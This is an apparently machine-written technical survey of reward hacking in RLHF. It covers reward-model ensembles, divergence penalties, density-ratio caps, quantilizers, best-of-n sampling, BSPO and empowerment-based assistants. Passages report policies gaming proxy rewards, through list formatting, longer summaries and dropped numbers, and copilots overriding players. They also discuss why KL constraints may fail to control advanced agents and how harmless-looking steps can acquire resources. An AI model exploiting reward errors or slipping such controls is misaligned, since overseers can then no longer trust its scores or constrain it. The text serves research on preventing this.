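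Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors in real reward models. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the reward data. They built "finetune" ensembles from reward models that shared a pretrained model, and "pretrain" ensembles from reward models with different pretrained models. In best-of-n summarization with the largest size and the mean rule, the pretrain ensemble's choices beat the starting policy's summaries 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for the finetune ensemble and 85.3 per cent for an average single model. They found that the lowest-score rule was generally worse than the alternatives, although cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller models on one task.

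Pretrain ensembles still fail to prevent several reward hacks. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from roughly 8 per cent in the preference data to about 50 per cent. Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the ensemble's members rewarded the same feature, so combining them didn't prevent the hack.

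Their explanation is that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the training data but underestimate it far away, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The policy can move to those outputs. Finetune ensembles, whose members share the same pretraining, are especially vulnerable to this. In the best-of-n tests, reward models with the same pretraining gave each other's top choices overly high scores, while those with different pretraining scored them much lower.

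*Helping or Herding?* uses human-labelled preferences, which may be why its conclusions are less favourable than those of Coste and colleagues. The amount of reward hacking measured also depended on the judge, and was higher with a PaLM 2 model that had not trained on the preference data than with a judge fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the scores alone can detect a shared error. Adding any amount h(y) to the true quality of each output and subtracting it from every model's error changes the shared error but leaves all the scores the same. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside information, such as an exact test of whether an answer is correct. A single stronger judge isn't enough, because its random errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble.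 They show that two outside measures with errors independent of each other solve this problem.

For light tails, they calculate how much correlated models help. If each of J models has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error is

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J ).

With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2. Their theorem also bounds how much the mean score overstates the quality of the best of K candidates. With normal errors of variance 1, no constant offset and K = 1,000, the expected overstatement is at most 3.7 for one model and 2.9 for five with ρ = 0.5. Adding more models can't bring this bound below 2.6.

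The theorem requires tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, which excludes cases (b) and (c). With heavier tails, a low correlation between the models' errors can be misleading. Suppose five models have independent normal errors of variance 1, except that all five also overrate one output in a million by 100 points. The correlation is about 0.01, so the formula treats the ensemble as 4.8 independent models, but a policy that finds the rare output gains about 100 points from all five models.

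### Estimating doubt from a few models

Even when errors are independent, scores from five models give a poor estimate of the errors' variance. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error of that estimate at 71 per cent, assuming a normal distribution. For Pareto errors with an index of 4 or less, the corresponding figure is infinite because it depends on the average fourth power of the error, which is itself infinite.

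An ensemble's variance estimate is usually much too low and occasionally much too high. Suppose each reward model has a 1 per cent chance of scoring a certain answer 100 points lower than the other models do. The true variance is 99. In an ensemble of five, there is a 95 per cent chance that no model gives the low score, so all the scores match and the estimated variance is zero. If one model gives the low score, the estimate is 2,000. The estimate is correct on average across many ensembles, but a developer trains only one.

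Optimization makes the underestimates of uncertainty more harmful, because the policy moves towards answers with high scores and low estimated uncertainty. In case (c), the variance is infinite, yet in half of all ensembles of five independent models the largest error is below 4, so a developer who looked at those scores would see little reason for concern.

AdvPO avoids this sampling problem by calculating its uncertainty from the training data. Its theoretical error bound has one term for uncertainty about the weights φ and a constant for everything else, but the penalty uses only the first term. If the features leave out something that matters to people, or if labellers consistently reward a flaw, the confidence region can be narrow and centred on the wrong reward.

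### When a divergence penalty is still necessary

An uncertainty penalty can work alone if its low estimate is correct everywhere. Let L(y) be a low estimate of the true reward r(y), with L(y) ≤ r(y) for every output, and let π̂ be the policy with the highest average L. For any other policy π*,

average r under π̂ ≥ average L under π̂ ≥ average L under π*.

The true reward of π̂ is therefore lower than that of π* by at most the average of r − L under π*. This bound holds for any error tail and any distance from the reference policy. Uncertainty about bad outputs that π* avoids does not loosen the bound, and a good skill that is rare under the reference policy can become common if its low estimate L is high enough.

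Ensembles rarely provide such an estimate. Suppose each of five models independently overrates 1 per cent of outputs. All five overrate the same output with probability 10^−10, but a language model can produce far more than 10^10 different texts. A policy with no other limit could put all its probability on the texts that all five overrate.

The difference between best-of-n and PPO in Coste and colleagues' experiments fits this account. Best-of-n draws only n samples from the reference policy, so it can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under that policy. With a density ratio of at most 12,500, the average case (c) error can still reach about 1,600 with one reward model, but only about 4 with the lowest of five independent scores. PPO has no such built-in limit, and the ensemble also needed a KL penalty when used with PPO.

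A KL penalty may be enough when clipping or the scoring method keeps every error small. When errors are large and independent with power-law tails, a chi-squared penalty is enough once the ensemble raises the tail index above 2. When all the models share an error, the divergence penalty must be as strong as with a single reward model. For example, a shared error with tail index 1.5 still needs a Rényi order above 3, however many models the ensemble contains.

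## Hard limits on support and density ratio

The penalties so far require some knowledge of the errors, such as their tail index or how much several reward models share them. A cap on the density ratio requires much less. If no output can become more than C times as likely as it was under the reference policy, expected damage is at most C times its value under that policy, provided that value is finite. A support constraint only bans outputs that are rare enough under the reference policy, and lets the new policy assign any probabilities to the rest.

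### Staying within the reward model's data

Behaviour-supported policy optimization (BSPO) is a support constraint for language models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a reward model is reliable on text like its training data and unreliable elsewhere, so it defines support by the preference data rather than the initial policy.

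Dai and colleagues estimate support one token at a time with a model called ScoreLM. Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a score. ScoreLM has both layers and is trained to score answers and to predict the next token of the answers in the preference data. A token counts as supported if its predicted probability is above 10^−4. In the theory the threshold is zero, but a neural network gives almost every token some positive probability, so a zero threshold would ban almost nothing.

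One experiment tested whether the proxy is less reliable when answers contain unsupported tokens. It paired each answer sampled from three ordinary PPO runs with an answer from the starting model. The proxy agreed with the gold model about which answer was better 72 to 76 per cent of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens. With unsupported tokens, agreement fell to between 58 and 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

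BSPO applies its penalty to the value function, which estimates the total future reward after each choice of token. In a given state s (the prompt and the text so far), the value of a token a is normally

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of Q over the policy's next token).

BSPO uses this rule for supported tokens. Every unsupported token instead gets Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the lowest possible reward forever. Theorems 1 to 3 show in four steps what happens when training repeatedly computes these values and then moves to the highest-valued tokens:

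1. Each update shrinks the difference between any two value estimates by a factor of at least γ, so the estimates converge to a single answer.
2. No token has a value below Q_min, so the next policy can always choose a supported token.
3. Once the policy uses only supported tokens, the Q_min entries have zero weight in the average, and supported tokens have the same values as in ordinary training.
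4. Each further step is therefore ordinary policy improvement restricted to supported tokens, and it continues until the policy is the best one available within the support.

Suppose a sentence can continue in two ways, one supported and worth 3 points, the other unsupported and worth −15. If the policy picks each half the time, the opening of the sentence has an expected value of −6. Once the policy stops choosing the unsupported continuation, the opening is worth 3.

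"Best" in step 4 means having the highest proxy reward. The theorem doesn't limit the error on supported answers, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that BSPO assumes a well-trained reward model.

### What the BSPO experiments found

In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 pairs to train proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy started from the instruction-tuned model Alpaca-7B. With BSPO, gold reward rose throughout training at all three proxy sizes. Most alternatives overoptimized, including plain PPO and ensembles of four reward models. The published algorithm also includes a KL term alongside the support constraint, but KL penalties alone failed at smaller divergences than BSPO reached.

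A further test used a reward model trained on UltraFeedback's original labels and let GPT-4o judge the answers. The table gives win rates against the starting model:

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The paper gives no error bars, so the small changes for PPO and the ensemble could be due to chance, but BSPO's lead at the end is fairly large. BSPO also did well against DPO and DPO+SFT, which train directly on preferences and won 26 and 30 per cent of their comparisons with it.

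BSPO worked well with thresholds from 10^−6 to 10^−4. It improved more slowly at 10^−3, which probably bans some good tokens, and at 10^−7, which probably allows some bad ones. These results support the claim that many of a reward model's mistakes lie outside its training data. They provide little evidence about rare, enormous errors within that data, because none of the experiments varied the tail of the error distribution.

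### One bad answer can take all the probability

For the three cases, suppose the preference data have the same distribution as the reference policy. If the harmful event in case (a) is a single token with probability one in a million, BSPO's threshold bans it. If the event is two consecutive tokens with probability 0.001 each, both tokens are supported, so the threshold lets the policy produce the event every time. An answer of 100 supported tokens can have a probability as low as 10^−400, so a threshold on tokens barely restricts whole answers.

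A threshold on whole answers is stricter, but it still allows large errors in the worst case. Suppose the policy may use only answers with a probability of at least one in a million under the reference policy. An answer with error x can be that likely only if errors of at least x are that likely, so x^(−a) must be at least 10^−6. The largest allowed error is therefore 100 in case (b) and 10,000 in case (c). The policy can give all its probability to that one answer, so these are also the highest possible average errors.

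Raising the threshold to one in 10,000 lowers the two figures to 22 and 464. It also bans every good answer rarer than that, and almost every individual long answer is rarer.

### The ratio cap and quantilizers

For any cost that is never negative, the guarantee of a ratio cap takes one line:

average cost under π = average under π₀ of (w × cost) ≤ C × average cost under π₀.

This guarantee does not depend on the variance of the cost, its correlation with the proxy, or the reason for the error, so it applies to misspecification as well as poor coverage. If the mean cost under the reference policy is infinite, as with a Pareto tail index of 1 or less, the guarantee is vacuous.

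A cap is also the only constraint that gives this guarantee for every possible cost. If some output had a ratio above C, the expected cost would grow more than C-fold when the cost is 1 on that output and 0 on all others.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based an agent design called a quantilizer on this idea. It ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the design as a compromise between a person and a maximizer when the base distribution reflects what a person would be likely to do. Actions in the top fraction have a density ratio of 1/q, and all others have a ratio of zero. A quantilizer that uses the top 10 per cent therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution.

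Among all policies whose density ratio to the reference distribution is at most C, the quantilizer with q = 1/C has the highest average proxy reward. The average is highest when the policy gives the top-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the top 1/C of the reference distribution, with each output's probability multiplied by C.

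This also gives the exact worst case for the proxy error, which comes from ranking outputs by the error itself. In a Pareto distribution, the largest 1/C of errors all lie above C^(1/a), and errors above a threshold average a/(a − 1) times that threshold. The highest average error is therefore

C^(1/a) × a/(a − 1),

or C^(1/a) times the mean under the reference policy. With a cap of 10:

| Limit | Case (a): highest probability | Case (b): highest mean error | Case (c): highest mean error |
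|---|---|---|---|
| No change from the reference | 0.0001% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Ban answers rarer than one in a million | 100% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ban answers rarer than one in 10,000 | 0 | 22 | 464 |
| Ratio cap of 10 | 0.001% | 3.2 | 13.9 |

A cap of 10 allows much more overall change than the earlier budgets of 0.1. The quantilizer's KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats, yet its average error in case (c) is still finite. A budget of 0.1 on the Rényi divergence of infinite order would mean a cap of about 1.105. The average error would rise by only 0.05 in case (b) and 0.21 in case (c), but the policy could hardly improve on the reference.

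An old objection to agents that aim only for a "good enough" result is that they might build a maximizer, because that could be an effective way to get it. A cap on the density ratio also limits this risk. If the reference policy launches a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with a cap of 10 does so at most one time in 100,000.

### How strong should the cap be?

A looser cap gives a higher proxy reward but multiplies the error by more. Suppose the proxy reward is standard normal under the reference policy, and the error is never negative and averages 0.01. The true reward is then at least the average proxy reward of the selected share minus 0.01 × C:

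| Share selected | Cap | Mean proxy reward | Mean error at most | Mean true reward at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1.76 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
| 2.6% | 38 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best at a cap of about 38 and becomes worthless soon after the cap passes 100. Finding the best cap requires estimating the average error under the reference policy. This is easier than estimating a tail index, but heavy tails make the typical estimate too low. In case (c), the average of a large sample is below the true mean about two-thirds of the time, because the sample misses the rarest errors.

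*When to use quantilization* makes the same assumption in terms of a teacher whose behaviour supplies the base distribution. The teacher may leave some failures out of the stated reward, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. If the missing part of the reward can be any cost that satisfies this assumption, the quantilizer gives the best possible lower bound on performance. If developers know more about the errors, such as their correlation with the true reward, a chi-squared penalty may give a better bound.

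### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling caps the density ratio at n, because the chance of drawing an output at least once in n draws is at most n times its reference probability. The same cap holds for any method that returns one of n reference samples, however it chooses among them.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied Rényi penalties, work out the divergence more precisely. Rank the outputs by score so that a reference sample has a uniformly distributed rank u between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density n·u^(n − 1), which reaches its maximum of n at the top rank. Putting this density into the definition of Rényi divergence gives the first part of their Theorem 5.3:

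D_α ≤ (1/(α − 1)) · log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ) ≤ log n.

For n = 10, the middle expression is 1.66 at order 2 and 1.87 at order 4. Its KL limit is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40.

The second part of the theorem applies their earlier reward bound to this divergence. If the reward is sub-Weibull with parameter θ, the average reward grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), up to constants. They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for such rewards. As with their penalty, the bound concerns only the proxy reward.

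The sub-Weibull assumption excludes cases (b) and (c), but a cap on the density ratio still limits the error in both. If the proxy ranks outputs entirely by error, best-of-10 has an average error of 2.9 in case (b) and 12.6 in case (c), slightly below the maximum that a cap of 10 allows. The average grows roughly as n^(1/a), reaching about 14 in case (b) and 270 in case (c) at n = 1,000. Best-of-n is safe only if n stays modest, and more computing power makes it tempting to raise n.

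Under the same cap on the density ratio, a quantilizer achieves a higher average proxy score than best-of-10 sampling. With a standard normal proxy, the top 10 per cent of outputs average 1.76, while the best of 10 averages 1.54. However, best-of-10 stays closer to the reference in KL divergence and doesn't require knowing each prompt's cutoff for the top 10 per cent.

### More samples without more optimization

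In best-of-n, the number n sets both the computing cost and the strength of the optimization. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two. Their method, inference-time pessimism, samples from a policy with a chi-squared penalty without training it. As in the order-2 solution described earlier, an output's target ratio rises linearly with its proxy reward above a threshold t:

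w(y) = max( proxy reward(y) − t, 0 ) / β.

The method draws N answers from the reference policy and chooses t so that their ratios average 1. It then considers the answers in turn, accepting each with probability proportional to its ratio, and returns the first one accepted. Since β sets the ratios, a larger N makes the calculation more accurate without making the policy more extreme. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that performance does not degrade as N grows, whereas best-of-N eventually suffers from reward hacking.

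Suppose the proxy gives 1 point to the harmful event in case (a) and 0 to everything else. With β = 0.1, inference-time pessimism raises the event's probability by a factor of at most about 11, to 0.0011 per cent, however many answers it draws. Best-of-10,000 raises it to 1 per cent.

This protection depends on the proxy reward having an upper limit. If the errors follow case (c), the ratio grows with the error, and the average error under the target policy is infinite. The only remaining limit on the ratio is N, the number of samples drawn, so drawing more samples allows more damage. Clipping the ratios as well would restore a fixed cap.

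### Rare skills and long answers

Like the divergence penalties, a cap on the density ratio limits how much a policy can improve at rare skills. If the reference policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, a policy with a cap of 10 can solve it at most 10 per cent of the time. A policy with only a support constraint could solve it every time.

A cap of 10 on the density ratio of whole answers is also very tight compared with ordinary training. It limits the KL divergence to ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, while a policy that differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token reaches 5 nats after 500 tokens.

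Developers can still cap the density ratio between a trained policy π and the reference policy π₀ when they sample from π. They draw an answer y from π and keep it with probability min(1, C·π₀(y)/π(y)). If they reject it, they return a fresh answer from π₀. Accepted answers contribute at most C·π₀(y) to the probability of returning y, and replacements add at most π₀(y), so the ratio never exceeds C + 1. If π is as far from π₀ as the policy above, most answers would be rejected and users would mainly see answers from π₀.

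### Caps over many steps

For an agent, a cap on each action is weaker than the same cap on the whole sequence, because the ratios multiply from step to step. Suppose the harmful event in case (a) takes six steps in a row, each with probability 0.1, so that its overall probability is one in a million. A cap of 10 on each step lets the policy raise every step's probability to 1, and the event can then happen every time. A cap of 10 on the whole sequence keeps the event's probability to at most one in 100,000, but leaves the agent very little freedom in a long task.

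MIRI notes that Taylor's original design behaves poorly in repeated games. It also behaves poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts over many steps, and assumes that costs are independent. To see why such an assumption helps, suppose the total cost is a sum of per-step costs, each of which depends only on the action taken at that step. A cap of 10 on each step then increases each term, and therefore the total, at most tenfold. The six-step event breaks this assumption because its first five steps do no harm on their own.

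Under the paper's assumption, the best policy can choose each action from the current state alone, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. But it is hard to know whether the assumption holds. Many of the plans that worry people, such as slowly acquiring control of resources, consist of steps that each look harmless.

### When the reference policy is itself learned

Every guarantee here is relative to the reference policy. If the reference policy causes harm 1 per cent of the time, a cap of 10 on the density ratio allows harm up to 10 per cent of the time. A reference policy learned by imitating people may also be unsafe even if those people are safe.

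Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million. Standard training hardly discourages this error, because it maximizes the log-likelihood of the demonstrations, and the misplaced probability lowers that by only 10^−6 nats per demonstration. After a million demonstrations, the total loss is 1 nat, which is weak evidence against the flawed imitator. If the action does 10^9 units of damage, the imitator's expected damage is 1,000 units. A policy whose density ratio to the imitator is capped at 10 can take the action ten times as often, which raises the expected damage to 10,000.

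The problem can be worse in unfamiliar situations. The imitator can be viewed as a weighted average of hypotheses about how people behave. In one hypothesis, people act normally until they meet a situation that never arose in the data, and then do something harmful. The data can't rule this out, so the hypothesis keeps some weight v, and the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least v times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. A policy that follows the hypothesis therefore has a density ratio to the imitator of at most 1/v and a KL divergence from it of at most log(1/v), however long the policy acts.

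If v is 0.001, a KL budget of 6.9 nats or a density-ratio cap of 1,000 permits the harmful policy outright. A cap of 10 still permits it about 1 per cent of the time. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about KL constraints in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, concluding that a KL constraint to a Bayesian imitator of a trusted policy can't reliably control an advanced agent.

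Their alternative replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The new reference gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the person for help. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the new reference gives it 0, and the agent can't take that action under any finite cap. The drawback is that the agent has to ask for help whenever the plausible models disagree, which will happen most often in new situations.

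## How assistants estimate human empowerment, and how large the errors can be

The guarantees in earlier sections depend on how large the proxy's errors can be. When an assistant trains on an estimate of a person's empowerment, the size of those errors depends mostly on the estimator. True empowerment has an upper limit whenever the person has finitely many actions, but some estimates have no upper limit. In this section, an error is the estimated empowerment minus the true empowerment. Empowerment can also differ from what is good for the person, and a better estimator would not fix that.

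### Empowerment as channel capacity

In information theory, the capacity of a channel is the most information that its input can carry about its output. Empowerment treats the world as a channel, with a person's actions as the input and a later state as the output:

empowerment(s) = max over p of I(A; S).

Here A is the person's next T actions starting from state s, S is the state that follows them, and p gives the probability of each action sequence. The mutual information I(A; S) is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about S.

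If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Suppose a person on a large grid can stay still or move one cell up, down, left or right:

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment (nats) | Cells within two steps | Empowerment (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 5 | 1.61 | 13 | 2.56 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.10 | 6 | 1.79 |
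| Boxed in on all sides | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An assistant that removes one of the boxes raises the trapped person's one-step empowerment from 0 to log 2, or 0.69 nats.

Having many possible outcomes does not give a person empowerment unless their actions influence which one occurs. If the wind moves them at random to one of five cells, their empowerment is zero. Partial control gives an intermediate value. A device with two buttons gives the person 0.69 nats if it always does what they pressed, but 0.37 nats if it does the opposite 10 per cent of the time.

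Empowerment appeals as an objective for assistants because it doesn't require working out what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) points out that an assistant that infers goals can settle on the wrong one, especially when the true goal isn't among the candidates it considers. Raising empowerment instead makes many goals easier to reach at once and leaves the choice among them to the person.

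### AvE: the spread of random rollouts

AvE (assistance via empowerment) adds a multiple of the person's estimated empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward. In a small grid, it estimates empowerment as the logarithm of the number of distinct end states in 1,000 simulated trajectories.

In the grid experiment, heavy blocks trap a simulated person, and the assistant can move the blocks. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials.

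| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.4 steps) | 100% (2.6) |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Empowerment, counted states | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |
| Empowerment, variance of end states | 99% (8.8) | 100% (6.7) |

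Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence. Assistance based on empowerment avoided this failure, but people took longer to reach their goals.

Counting distinct states is meaningless in a continuous space, so AvE uses the variance of the end states instead. Du and colleagues tested this version in Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. A "copilot" that could not see the landing site adjusted the player's controls, and its bonus came from the variance of final positions over 10 random rollouts. Twenty people played 50 episodes with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player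 and hovered.

A count-based estimate from 1,000 trajectories can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so it can't overstate empowerment by more than that. A variance-based estimate has no such limit unless the space is bounded, as in Lunar Lander, where the game ends when the craft leaves the screen.

A simple model shows how variance can become heavy-tailed. Suppose small differences between rollouts grow by a factor e^g at each step, so that after T steps the variance is exp(2gT). If g varies between states with an exponential distribution of mean m, then

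P(variance > v) = P( g > log v / (2T) ) = v^(−1/(2mT)).

This is a Pareto distribution with tail index 1/(2mT). With T = 10 and m = 1/30, the index is 1.5, as in case (c). Doubling the rollout length halves the index to 0.75, which makes the mean infinite. True empowerment over 10 steps with Lunar Lander's six actions is at most 10 log 6, or 17.9 nats. Using the logarithm of the variance would remove the heavy tail, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable has a light-tailed exponential distribution.

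Using variance also means counting noise as control, which the logarithm would not fix. The windy cell above has high variance but no empowerment. Du and colleagues say that their measure assumes the same low level of noise everywhere and is sensitive to noise that differs between states. An assistant that optimized this measure hard could raise its score by moving the person to a noisier state.

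### ESR: learned scores for future states

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces rollouts with a learned model. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), also changes the target to effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between the person's current action and a future state, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. It leaves out the maximum over p, so options that the person never uses don't count.

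The future state lies a random number of steps ahead, with nearer states more likely. ESR estimates the information in three steps:

1. One network turns the current state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers φ. A second does the same without the person's action, giving φ′. A third turns a future state g into a list ψ(g).
2. Contrastive training makes the score φ·ψ(g) high when g really followed and low when g comes from another part of the data. It does the same for φ′·ψ(g).
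3. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores, (φ − φ′)·ψ(g).

With perfect training, this difference equals log( P(g | state, both actions) / P(g | state, assistant's action) ) plus a constant. Its average is the mutual information plus that constant. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over long horizons, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward of a roughly rational person whose possible goals are spread evenly over all states.

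On the grid task with two obstacles, ESR and AvE ended up about level. With five or more, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The researchers then tried Overcooked, a cooking game for two players, with a model trained to imitate people as the human player. Average scores were:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
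| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In tests without real people, ESR beat the random assistant by 21 to 40 per cent, which is a fairer measure of its value than its lead over AvE.

ESR's reward would be light-tailed if the probabilities were exact. Suppose the person chooses action a with probability π(a), independently of the assistant's current action. The chance of reaching g when the action is unknown is then at least π(a) times the chance of reaching it after a, so the log ratio is at most log(1/π(a)). For the log ratio to exceed x, the person must pick an action with probability below e^(−x). With n actions, the total probability of doing so is at most n·e^(−x).

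The learned scores have no such limit. They are products of network outputs, and the published algorithm doesn't normalize or clip them. Training constrains them only on states like those already visited, so an unfamiliar state could get a score far outside the possible range. But ESR keeps retraining the networks on the assistant's latest experience, so it can correct an overestimate after the assistant starts to exploit it.

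A variant in the paper's appendix is more worrying. To remove the randomness of sampling g, Myers and colleagues assume that ψ has a normal distribution and derive a reward proportional to

exp(½‖φ‖²) · (φ − φ′)·φ.

With perfect training the exponential would be constant, because a density ratio must average 1, but in an imperfect network it varies. If the entries of φ vary between states like independent normal variables with variance σ², the exponential has a power-law tail with index 1/σ², apart from logarithmic factors. The index is 1.5 when σ² is two-thirds, and the mean is infinite when σ² is 1 or more. The researchers suggest this version when the ordinary reward is too noisy, but they found it less effective in practice.

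### Empower: leaving the unpredictable part to the person

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant that suggests how a program might continue. When the next stretch of code is predictable, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the result. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

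Training needs only finished programs. The method cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the actual continuation was. It then fine-tunes the assistant on the longest piece of that continuation for which

−log₂(probability of the piece) < η.

The piece must have a probability of at least 80 per cent when η = 0.32, but only about 6 per cent when η = 4.

The entropy of a person's next token is an upper bound on empowerment, because the token can't carry more information about the future than its entropy. Empower estimates that entropy from a single sample, the token the person actually wrote. The bound can be loose. A programmer choosing between two equally good variable names is as unpredictable as one choosing between two algorithms, but only the choice of algorithm matters much.

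In the simulated tests, one language model acted as the programmer and another as the assistant on 554 competitive programming problems, with η = 0.32. The table shows the share of problems solved with Empower and with the best of the other assistants, which were either untrained or trained on pieces of fixed or random length.

| Assistant model | Gemma 27B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative | Llama 70B as programmer: Empower | Best alternative |
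|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The standard errors are 1 to 2 points, so every gap is clear except the one between 21.8 and 19.8 per cent. The published figures don't include a result for the simulated programmer working alone, so they rank the assistants without showing how much any of them helps.

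Eighteen people then tried Empower with η = 4 and the untrained model limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the untrained model's, and later deleted 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower, compared with 12.9 with the untrained model. Empower's suggestions were half as long and less frequent, at about 208 per person compared with 333, so each person accepted fewer from Empower (about 17) than from the untrained model (about 21). Participants may have preferred Empower partly because it interrupted them less. A comparison with an untrained assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions would have tested this.

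Empower's estimate has no upper limit. A token to which the model gives probability 10^−12 counts as 40 bits, although true empowerment per token can't exceed 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000. If people wrote exactly as the model predicts, estimates this large would be exponentially rare, by the same argument as for ESR's exact ratios. Otherwise, their frequency depends on how badly the model predicts what people write.

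These errors do little damage in Empower because the method checks only whether the estimate is above η. An estimate of 40 bits ends the suggestion at the same place as one of 4,000. The assistant also learns by copying chosen text, so it never searches for outputs that score highly. Using the same quantity as a reward for reinforcement learning would remove both protections.

### Estimating a language-model agent's own empowerment

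The most direct check on a learned estimator comes from EELMA, which measures the agent's influence instead of the person's. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use it to judge how capable an agent is without giving it tasks. EELMA converts text observations into short lists of numbers and subtracts one contrastive score from another, much as ESR does.

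In two small text games, EELMA's estimates differed from values counted from recorded transitions by a root-mean-square error over states of 0.056 bits in a gridworld and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. These errors were considerable, since the agents' average empowerment in similar versions of the games was about 0.2 and 0.3 bits. When a language model reworded the observations, EELMA's errors stayed about the same, while counting had errors of 0.302 and 0.438 bits because it treated each wording as a new state.

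When an agent typed a wrong password on a shopping site, EELMA's average estimate was −0.11 bits, which is impossible because mutual information is never negative. Song and colleagues attribute the negative value to sampling variation and approximation error. They also note that contrastive training leaves an unknown amount in each score that can depend on the current observation and action. Unlike EELMA's, ESR's training loss also compares each future state with alternative starting points, which forces this amount to be constant if training is perfect.

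Other surprising scores reflected the models' real influence on what they saw next, not estimation errors. In one customer-service test, weaker models had high measured empowerment because they made up many different invalid commands and received many different error messages.

### What limits each estimate

A person's true empowerment has an upper limit if they have finitely many possible actions. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives the standard result that mutual information lies between 0 and the logarithm of the number of values a variable can take. If the person instead has a continuous control, such as a joystick, only noise limits their empowerment.

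The contrastive objective, InfoNCE, has a ceiling of its own. For each true pair of present and future, it computes

log( exp(true pair's score) / average of exp(score) over N candidates ),

where the candidates include the true pair. The average is therefore at least 1/N of the numerator, and the result can't exceed log N. With EELMA's batches of 256, that is 5.5 nats. This ceiling applies to the training objective. The quantity that ESR and EELMA report is a difference of raw scores, which can be larger.

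Some other estimators work with density ratios and have no ceiling. A common one, based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, is

average of f over true pairs − log( average of exp(f) over shuffled pairs ),

where f is a learned score. Here the true pairs are not in the second average. A network that gives every recorded true pair a score of 100 and every sampled shuffled pair a score of 0 reports 100 nats, whatever the truth is.

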